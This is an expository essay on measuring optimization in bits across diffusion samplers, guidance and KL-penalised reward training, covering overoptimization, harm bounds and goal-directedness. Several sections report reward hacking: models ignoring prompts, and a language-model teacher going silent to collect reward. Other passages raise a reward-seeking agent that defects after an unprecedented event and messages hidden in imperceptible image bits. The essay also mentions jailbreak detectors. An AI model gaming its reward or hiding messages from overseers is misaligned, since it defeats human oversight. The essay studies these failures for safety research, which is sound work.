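The log-odds in favour of the true class have mean λ/2 and variance λ, so the label settles around λ = 1. For the two humps, this happens at a noise level of about 4, which is the distance between them. As λ rises from 0.1 to 10, the label entropy of two equally common classes falls from 0.98 bits to 0.21. When the noise is much wider than either class, this rise in λ requires a tenfold drop in the noise level, or just over three halvings.

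Whether the transition looks sudden depends on how progress through the noising process is measured. Handke and colleagues show that with the variance-preserving process, the transition's width becomes very small in high dimensions relative to the time at which it occurs, so it looks like a sharp step. With a process that adds noise without shrinking the signal, the transition stays spread out. But λ depends only on the ratio of noise to signal, so the two transitions are equally wide when measured in halvings of that ratio.

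Handke and colleagues then applied the estimator to EDM2-XS, a model that generates 512 × 512 images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For most classes, the label entropy fell fastest within the same middle range of noise levels. For tiger sharks, it fell at higher noise and over a wider range, while for paintbrushes it fell much later in the run, at lower noise.

These curves show when a decision happens, but not how many bits it takes. Choosing between one ImageNet class and the other 999 takes only about 0.011 bits, which is too little to estimate well. Handke and colleagues therefore gave each side a prior probability of one half, which raises the maximum to 1 bit. In tests on mixtures of 200 Gaussian classes, this change was the largest source of bias in the estimator. The bias shrank in higher dimensions and didn't affect when the entropy collapsed.

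Text prompts allow more specific labels. Using Stable Diffusion 1.5, Handke and colleagues compared the prompt "A wooden chair" with versions that added one attribute. Blue walls and a black-and-white style were settled early, a window was settled later, and a cat was settled last. Prompts about sports cars and orange cats gave a similar order, with global changes settled before small objects. The method fails when the output doesn't follow the prompt, as when a requested cat never appeared, or when the extra words change more than the intended attribute.

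### Guidance as an intervention

The only intervention in the 2026 study was guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the class. Handke and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the best image quality, both with guidance throughout the run and with guidance only within a range of noise levels. Over a full run, the noise level fell from 80 to 0.002. Lower values are better for FID and for FD-DINOv2, a similar measure that uses a newer image model. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region covered by the generated ones.

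| Noise levels with guidance | Tuned for | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 0.27 | FID | 3.55 | 126.8 | 0.752 |
| 5.28 to 0.93 | FD-DINOv2 | 7.20 | 87.8 | 0.723 |
| All | FID | 4.96 | 131.65 | 0.752 |
| All | FD-DINOv2 | 7.42 | 101.15 | 0.686 |

Guidance between noise levels 5.28 and 0.93 made most classes settle earlier, at higher noise. Guidance between 1.50 and 0.27 mainly refined features within the class. It had little effect on when the class settled, because most of the label entropy was already gone. Guidance throughout the run, at the strong setting tuned for FD-DINOv2, made the class settle much closer to the start.

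So an intervention changes the class decision most when it acts before the label has settled. The experiment doesn't show that one can pick the best range from label entropy, because Handke and colleagues found the ranges by searching over two quality scores. The scores also favoured different ranges.

### Critical windows in images

A critical window is a short part of the run in which one feature of the output becomes fixed. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, look for one by adding noise to a finished image, denoising it again and checking whether the feature survived. As they add more noise, the result goes from nearly the same image to an unrelated one. The window is the range of noise levels over which the feature goes from nearly always surviving to surviving only by chance. The test also works for deterministic samplers, because all the randomness can come from the added noise.

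Li and Chen generated 250 pictures of cars with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 500 steps. They added noise to each picture, then denoised it. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, labelled the background, size and colour before and after this process. The share of pictures that kept their background fell by 25% between 480 and 490 steps of noising. The share that kept the car's size fell by 15% between 470 and 490 steps, and the share that kept its colour fell less sharply, mostly between 450 and 470. Erasing the background and size takes more noise than erasing the colour, so the sampler determines those two features first.

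A second test used 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and 100 steps. Agreement on gender, again according to CLIP, fell from over 80% at step 80 to roughly 50% at step 84. The person's gender, which accounts for at most one bit, is therefore largely determined within four steps near the start of generation. Li and Chen suggest that developers who want more varied images could intervene during those steps.

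A sampler can also determine features in a nested order. One of Li and Chen's synthetic examples has four narrow Gaussian clusters at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. Noise on the scale of 200 hides which member of a pair a point came from, but only noise on the scale of 30,000 hides which pair. Generation goes from high noise to low, so the sampler determines the pair first and then the member. Each choice accounts for one bit, even though the choice of pair moves the output 150 times as far as the choice of member.

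### Critical windows in text

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) extends the theory to any sampler that reverses a gradual loss of information. For a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding noise corresponds to deleting the end of a text, and denoising corresponds to writing a new ending.

Their theorem uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose brown cats are a subset of cats, and cats are a subset of all the outputs. Degrade the brown cats until two conditions hold:

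- Degraded brown cats differ from degraded cats in general by at most ε.
- Degraded cats still differ from degraded non-cats by at least 1 − ε².

Restoring the degraded brown cats then produces cats in general, to within a total variation distance of

ε (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is how many times as common non-cats are as cats. With ε = 0.01 and equal numbers of each, the error is at most 0.017. The colour has been lost and the species kept, so at this point in generation the species has settled and the colour hasn't. The result doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and it doesn't require the classes to have a particular shape, as Li and Chen's earlier theorem did. But it doesn't guarantee that any level of noise meets both conditions.

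Windows can be very narrow in discrete data. Suppose a masking sampler chooses between two long strings that differ in 100 places. Revealing any one of those places settles the choice. When a random 0.1% of the symbols are visible, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 places has been revealed. When 4.5% are visible, that chance is 1%.

Li and colleagues tested three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, and found that critical windows often coincided with mistakes in the models' reasoning. The theory also covers jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. If safe answers nearly always open with a refusal, the first few tokens determine whether the answer will be safe. Li and colleagues built jailbreak detectors from a related likelihood ratio. For five kinds of jailbreak, the detectors flagged harmful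 prompts at 5 to 10 times the rate of harmless ones.

### The choice of label

An objection to all of these measurements is that the analyst chooses the label. The lowest binary digit of one pixel counts as one bit, the same as whether the image shows a cat or a dog. An analyst who is free to choose any label can find a feature that is decided at almost any point in the run.

The theory that Handke and colleagues build on requires a label to remain almost certain under a small amount of noise. This excludes the last digit of a pixel but allows a watermark strong enough to survive the noise. The theory also gives no reason to track a car's background rather than its colour.

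A badly chosen label can also hide a fault. Suppose a CIFAR-10 sampler stores one picture from each class and returns one of the ten at random. The classes appear with exactly the right frequencies, and the label entropy falls from 3.3 bits to zero during each run, as it should. But the sampler's output has only 3.3 bits of variety in total, while a good sampler's has thousands. The label entropy doesn't show this because all the missing variety is within the classes.

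Calling detail imperceptible is also a choice of label. Ho and colleagues' code used 6,052 bits, or about 756 bytes, per picture for fine detail. A sampler could in principle hide a message of several hundred characters there without any visible change, and no label based on what people see would reflect it.

Handke and colleagues point out that the entropy of a full set of classes adds together many separate decisions, so a single curve can't show which of them is happening at any given point. They recommend splitting the classes into two groups and measuring one distinction at a time. Some features don't divide into classes. Li and Chen give the example of an orange car, which should take less noise to turn red or yellow than purple. Their theorems apply only to clearly separated groups, so they don't cover colour, height or orientation when these vary continuously.

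## What the bits say about alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. For image samplers, it mostly concerns steering a trained model toward outputs that score well on some reward, so the relevant bits are those gained over the base model rather than over noise.

The two counts can move in opposite directions. Suppose the base model follows the earlier eight-outcome target, which gives four outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If further training makes those four outcomes equally likely, the count relative to a uniform baseline falls from 1.25 bits to 1 bit, while the count relative to the base model rises from 0 to 0.25 bits.

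### Tilted distributions

Reward training often maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

E_q r − β KL(q‖p)

Here p is the base model's distribution, q is the new one, r is the reward, and β is the price of each nat of divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best q, which is the tilted distribution

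p_r(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley show that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing KL(q‖p_r). So a sampler trained this way still has a distribution as its target, not a single best output.

The tilted distribution's divergence from the base model, in nats, is

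KL(p_r‖p) = E_{p_r} r / β − ln Z

For example, suppose the two-humped sampler gets a reward of 1 for outputs to the right of zero and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, 73% of the outputs land on the right, which takes 0.16 bits of optimization. With β = 0.25, 98% do, which takes 0.87 bits. The optimization never exceeds 1 bit, because half of the base model's outputs already have a reward of 1.

If the reward has no maximum, the KL divergence from the base distribution can grow without limit. Suppose the base is a standard Gaussian and the reward is x. Tilting shifts the Gaussian to the right by 1/β, which gives a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) nats. Raising the average reward by 1 therefore takes 0.72 bits, and raising it by 10 takes 72 bits.

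### Guidance and its nominal target

Guidance steers a sampler without further training. Classifier-free guidance, the usual form in text-to-image models, replaces the score with

γ ∇ log p_t(x|c) + (1 − γ) ∇ log p_t(x)

where c is the prompt or class and γ is the guidance strength. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling. With no noise, the formula is the score of a distribution proportional to p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ), which many people take to be the sampler's target. By Bayes' rule, this is also proportional to p(x) p(c|x)^γ. It is therefore a tilted distribution, with the unconditional model as its base and log p(c|x) as its reward.

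*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that guidance need not sample from this target. To reach a target, a sampler needs the scores of noisy versions of it. Guidance instead adds noise to p(x|c) and p(x) separately and combines them afterwards. The order of adding noise and raising to a power matters, so the guided scores don't generally belong to noisy versions of any single distribution.

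Bradley and Nakkiran solve exactly the case where the full data distribution is Gaussian with variance 2 and the distribution of data with the chosen label is Gaussian with variance 1. The table gives the variance of the guided outputs, with the KL divergence from unguided conditional sampling in brackets.

| γ | Nominal target | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (0 bits) | 1.00 (0 bits) | 1.00 (0 bits) |
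| 3 | 0.50 (0.14 bits) | 0.39 (0.24 bits) | 0.25 (0.46 bits) |
| 5 | 0.33 (0.31 bits) | 0.22 (0.53 bits) | 0.06 (1.32 bits) |

The two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance, but guidance makes their distributions differ from each other and makes both narrower than the nominal target. At γ = 5, the deterministic sampler applies more than four times as many bits of optimization as the target requires.

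In a second example, the data form two well-separated clusters and the prompt selects one of them. The nominal target is then almost identical to the selected cluster, so guidance should change very little. But in simulations with exact scores, both samplers shifted the cluster, and the deterministic one also made it lopsided.

Bradley and Nakkiran explain the stochastic case by splitting each small step into an ordinary deterministic step for p(x|c) and a noisy step toward a sharper distribution, with strength 2γ − 1 instead of γ. The guidance strength alone therefore doesn't determine how many bits guidance adds, and finding that number requires measuring the outputs.

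### Rewards that rise while the images get worse

Without a KL penalty, a diffusion model trained on rewards can learn to ignore its prompts. *PRDP* (2024) used DDPO, an early reward-training method, without such a penalty to train Stable Diffusion on prompts that named 45 common animals. The reward favored attractive images and took no account of the prompt, and the model learned to generate similar images for all the prompts. *DPOK* (2023) combined reward training with a KL penalty, and reported an example in which the model kept both image quality and agreement with the prompt.

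More recent models show the same pattern. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rewards: GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, and the accuracy of text in the picture. They then scored the images with HPSv3, a model of human preferences not used in training, and measured how much images for the same prompt differed.

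| Training | Reward used in training | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval: base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval: no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval: KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval: GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| Text: base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text: no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text: KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text: GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

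(The rows with an ordinary KL penalty also omit a step that rescales rewards. Omitting it without adding a penalty helped only slightly.)

The ordinary penalty protected quality and diversity but slowed the gain in reward. GARDO, the method He and colleagues propose, applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. It also gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest, and occasionally replaces the reference model with the current one.

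Replacing the reference makes the penalty harder to interpret as a limit on total change, because a model can stay close to each new reference and still drift far from the base model. When a Gaussian moves, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so ten successive shifts of 0.1 bits each in the same direction put it 10 bits from the original, rather than the 1 bit you would get by adding them.

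*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several training methods on the same base model at similar GenEval scores. The base model scored 0.63 on GenEval and 0.302 on a measure of visual diversity. Earlier methods raised GenEval to about 0.95, but diversity fell to between 0.095 and 0.155. Passaro and colleagues note that the usual preference scores can't detect this loss because each score is based on a single image.

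They also criticize the usual KL penalty, which compares the new sampler's steps with the base model's. It measures the divergence between whole sampling paths, which is only an upper bound on the divergence between outputs. The penalty can therefore be positive even when the new sampler reaches the same distribution by a different path. Their remedy keeps the penalty and adds a reward based on a group of images. At a GenEval score of 0.96, the three versions of this method had a diversity of 0.193 to 0.225, compared with 0.174 for the same training method with only the usual penalty.

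These comparisons list the penalty weight β but not the resulting output divergence. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) plots reward against KL for two image models and penalty weights from 0.1 to 50. It concludes that the best weight depends on the model, and that finding it requires retraining that takes a lot of compute.

The trade-off extends beyond particular image rewards. In *WTF?!* (2026), quadrupling the reward scale raised a preference score by 0.023 and lowered two diversity measures by 0.022 and 0.013. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that a crystal structure model trained toward a target density without a KL penalty could stop producing chemically reasonable crystals.

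### How many bits a reward can support

Research on language models has measured the relation between reward and KL more directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained "proxy" reward models to imitate a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment. They then optimized against the proxy. As the KL divergence from the initial model grew, the gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy prefers, followed

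R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight). The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and all further optimization makes the answers worse.

The useful number of bits should depend on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. A policy learns about the rewards from M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move at most K nats from the base model. Its gain in true reward is at most

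σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)})

where s is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K is the same as for the tilted Gaussian. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N Gaussian draws is only about σ√(2 ln N) above average.

With 300,000 comparisons and every answer relevant, the useful budget is about 19 bits. Ten times as much data adds only 3.3 bits. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They did not test image models.

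Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also argue for limited optimization. They give conditions under which an advanced system that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective tends to produce catastrophic outcomes, while random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

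### How a KL limit bounds harm

A limit on KL divergence also restricts how common a rare event can become. Let a be the probability of some harmful output under the base model, and b its probability under the new model. "Harmful" and "not harmful" are two values of a label, and a label's divergence can't exceed that of the whole output. Therefore

KL(q‖p) ≥ b log₂(b/a) + (1 − b) log₂((1 − b)/(1 − a))

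This bound holds for every event at once, including events nobody has thought of, and it doesn't depend on the reward. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes 19.9 bits. If the base model never produces an event, no finite number of bits is enough to make it certain.

The same formula gives the minimum divergence for any reward between 0 and 1 whose average rises from a to b. Raising GenEval from 0.63 to 0.95 takes at least 0.42 bits per image, and raising text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93 takes at least 0.45, so neither gain required a large change in the model's distribution. In He and colleagues' GenEval run without a penalty, diversity fell by more than a quarter, which suggests that the distribution changed much more than the gain in reward required.

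The bound gives weak protection against rare disasters. A limit of 5 bits allows a one-in-a-million event to reach a probability of about 29%. This is possible because the bits are averaged over the new model's runs, and the model can behave like the base model whenever it doesn't produce the event, which lowers the average. Even a one-in-a-trillion event can reach 14%. Keeping a one-in-a-million event below one in a thousand would require a limit of about 0.0085 bits.

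Limiting the density ratio q/p gives more protection. The limit can apply to the ratio's average over the new model's outputs, which some learning theorists call a coverage coefficient, or, more strictly, to its maximum. The table shows the highest probability that a one-in-a-million event can reach under each of the three limits. All three are in bits, so a 5-bit limit on the ratio allows an average or maximum of 2⁵ = 32.

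| Limit | On KL divergence | On the average ratio | On the maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 6.8% | 0.10% | 0.0002% |
| 5 bits | 29% | 0.56% | 0.0032% |
| 10 bits | 55% | 3.2% | 0.10% |

With a maximum ratio of 32, the event's probability is at most 32 in a million. Quantilization, an earlier proposal for safer optimization, stays within such a limit by drawing at random from the best-scoring fraction of the base model's outputs. Drawing from the top 1/32 gives a KL divergence of exactly 5 bits. Best-of-32 selection stays within the same limit, because it can pick a harmful output only if one appears among the 32 draws. Two methods can have the same KL divergence but very different worst cases.

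The choice of penalty also seems to matter in practice. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested several training methods on text summaries. With a weak penalty, all the earlier methods over-optimized except χPO, which adds a penalty related to the average density ratio. The paper's own method also avoided over-optimizing, at a much lower KL divergence.

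How well a limit on the ratio prevents harm depends on the base model. If harmful outputs already make up 5% of the base model's samples, a maximum ratio of 32 allows the sampler to produce them every time. The number of images generated matters too, because an event with a probability of 32 in a million will happen about 32 times in a million images.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether limiting KL divergence also ensures that a higher reward means better results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their analysis, the proxy reward is true utility plus an error. If the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under an exponential distribution, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL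 divergence and no gain in utility.

Suppose, for example, that the proxy reward exceeds any large value t with probability 1/t³ under the base model. A new model can produce outputs with rewards above one million in 1 of every 100,000 runs and otherwise match the base model. This raises the average reward by at least 10 and takes about 0.0004 bits. Raising the threshold to one billion and lowering the frequency to 1 in 100 million still increases the average by at least 10, but takes less than a millionth of a bit. If the reward instead has a standard Gaussian distribution under the base model, a gain of 10 takes 72 bits.

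If the true utility has light tails, a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny change in its average. All the extra reward in the heavy-tailed example therefore comes from error.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If utility and error are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average utility grow without limit. This can fail without independence, even if the average error is zero at every level of utility. Suppose that utility follows a standard Gaussian, and that the error is zero except when utility is between −1 and 1, where it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high rewards then come mostly from outputs with ordinary utility and large errors, so selecting for them brings the average utility back to zero.

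Kwa and colleagues tested real reward models by scoring 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences from a language model. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best sequence they found for 1% of answers would have taken about 19 bits and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a small part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out heavy tails elsewhere.

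A bounded reward prevents this failure. GenEval and text accuracy can't exceed 1, so heavy tails don't explain why He and colleagues' images got worse. Dependence between reward and error is a more likely explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Gao and colleagues' results, since light-tailed, independent errors should not have caused a decline. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds that, for optimizers that use exponential tilting, even strong guarantees about the proxy, covering every possible state, can allow a catastrophe in the limit of strong optimization.

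### Base models that imitate a trusted source

The harm bound assumes harmful events are rare under the base model. But a base model usually only approximates the people or data its developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a new model and the trusted source can both be close to the base model but infinitely far from each other.

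Suppose a base image model draws from the correct distribution 99% of the time and produces an impossible picture the other 1%. The data's divergence from this model is only 0.0145 bits, so removing the flaw would barely reduce the loss in ordinary training. A reward-trained version that always produces impossible pictures has a divergence of 6.6 bits from the base model and an infinite divergence from the data.

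Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for an ideal Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator assigns weight to every program that could explain the trusted person's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. For each program, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then pursues the reward by any means. The two fit the past data equally well, so if the second is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

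A reward-seeking agent can wait for the event and then follow the second program. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits, however long it runs afterwards. (The earlier baseline of randomly generated programs has the same property.) More training data doesn't remove this option. It only raises the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event, and does so extremely slowly.

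Their experiment used the language model Mixtral as a teacher talking to a student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and the KL limits were 10 and 20 nats per conversation, or about 14 and 29 bits. The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counted as neutral and reliably earned half of the maximum reward. It used much of its KL budget early in the conversation to establish the silence, and continuing the silence used little more.

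When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged the original model better than the 20-nat version in 88.7% of cases and better than the 10-nat version in 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total KL limit, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the total KL, not the KL per token. The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple behaviour that needs little KL, but it doesn't test the claim that highly capable agents would find catastrophic strategies.

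Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation that remains plausible, and gives the leftover probability to asking for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the agent's KL divergence from this base model is at least its divergence from the trusted source, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this base model with a practical amount of computation.

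### Do bits indicate goals?

Some concerns about AI involve systems that pursue goals, so it would be useful if a high bit count indicated such a system. Flint's essay offers two other signs. One is robustness to disturbances, which Flint's definition requires. The other is retargetability, meaning that a very small change to the system can give it a different target. For example, changing a few memory registers can send a robot to a new location, whereas no tiny change makes a ball roll to a different place in a valley.

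Neither property follows from the bit count. The deterministic and stochastic versions of the two-humped sampler are both 2.34 bits from Gaussian noise, but only the stochastic one recovers from a wrong starting distribution. Text-to-image models are highly retargetable because changing one word of the prompt changes the target. But a program that looks up a stored picture for each prompt is retargetable in the same way, and few people would say it has goals.

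MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure based on prediction. A system is goal-directed toward a utility function u if the hypothesis that it is pursuing u predicts its behaviour better than a uniformly random guess does. For a single choice d, the measure is

max over β of E_π log₂ (π_β(d) / uniform(d))

where π is the system's actual behaviour and π_β is the uniform distribution tilted by the exponential of βu. Here a larger β means a stronger pursuit of u. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, when it could go left or right, scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit.

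Rescaling u doesn't change the measure, and it is zero if the system behaves randomly or can't affect u. However, it gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese the same score as one that always seeks it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the avoiding mouse's score negative.

When a system makes a single choice and does better than chance, this equals Garrabrant's measure with the arguments swapped and a uniform baseline. The varied and repetitive image samplers therefore both score 0.53 bits for the goal of sharpness.

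We have to fix the utility function before looking at the behaviour, just as we do with a sampler's target. If we choose u = log p after observing that a sampler follows p, then setting β = 1 predicts its output distribution exactly, and the score equals KL(p‖μ) for a uniform baseline μ. Every sampler then gets the highest goal-directedness score its bit count allows. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to unknown goals by searching a class of utility functions, but the result depends on how broad that class is.

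Murfet's *Cognitive Work and AI Safety* suggests a broader use for bits. It defines cognitive work as directed changes in the world's information that are unlikely to happen by chance, and compares data centres to power plants. On this view, a large concentration of cognitive work could be dangerous even if no individual system is misaligned, because many systems together could create patterns that people can't control.

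A sceptical commenter replied that physical work is a useful concept because it obeys the laws of thermodynamics, and asked what laws cognitive work obeys. Algorithms can be copied, and a password can unlock a great deal of optimization. A network trained on pseudorandom labels may have undergone as much optimization as a useful language model and still be worthless.

The commenter's last example has a close parallel among samplers. A sampler that replays 50,000 stored photographs is 24,560 bits from random pixels, exactly as far as one that replays 50,000 stored pictures of random static.

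Murfet answered that the relevant laws are those of information theory, and that a model does useful work only if its information is connected to a question someone has. For example, a model that rules out two of four equally likely answers to a chemistry question provides 1 bit. This deals with the random labels, but it requires measuring information about a particular question, which the total bit count doesn't give. When another commenter asked how to measure cognitive work in general, Murfet had no mathematical model but suggested inferring it from other quantities, as physicists infer work from changes in energy and heat.
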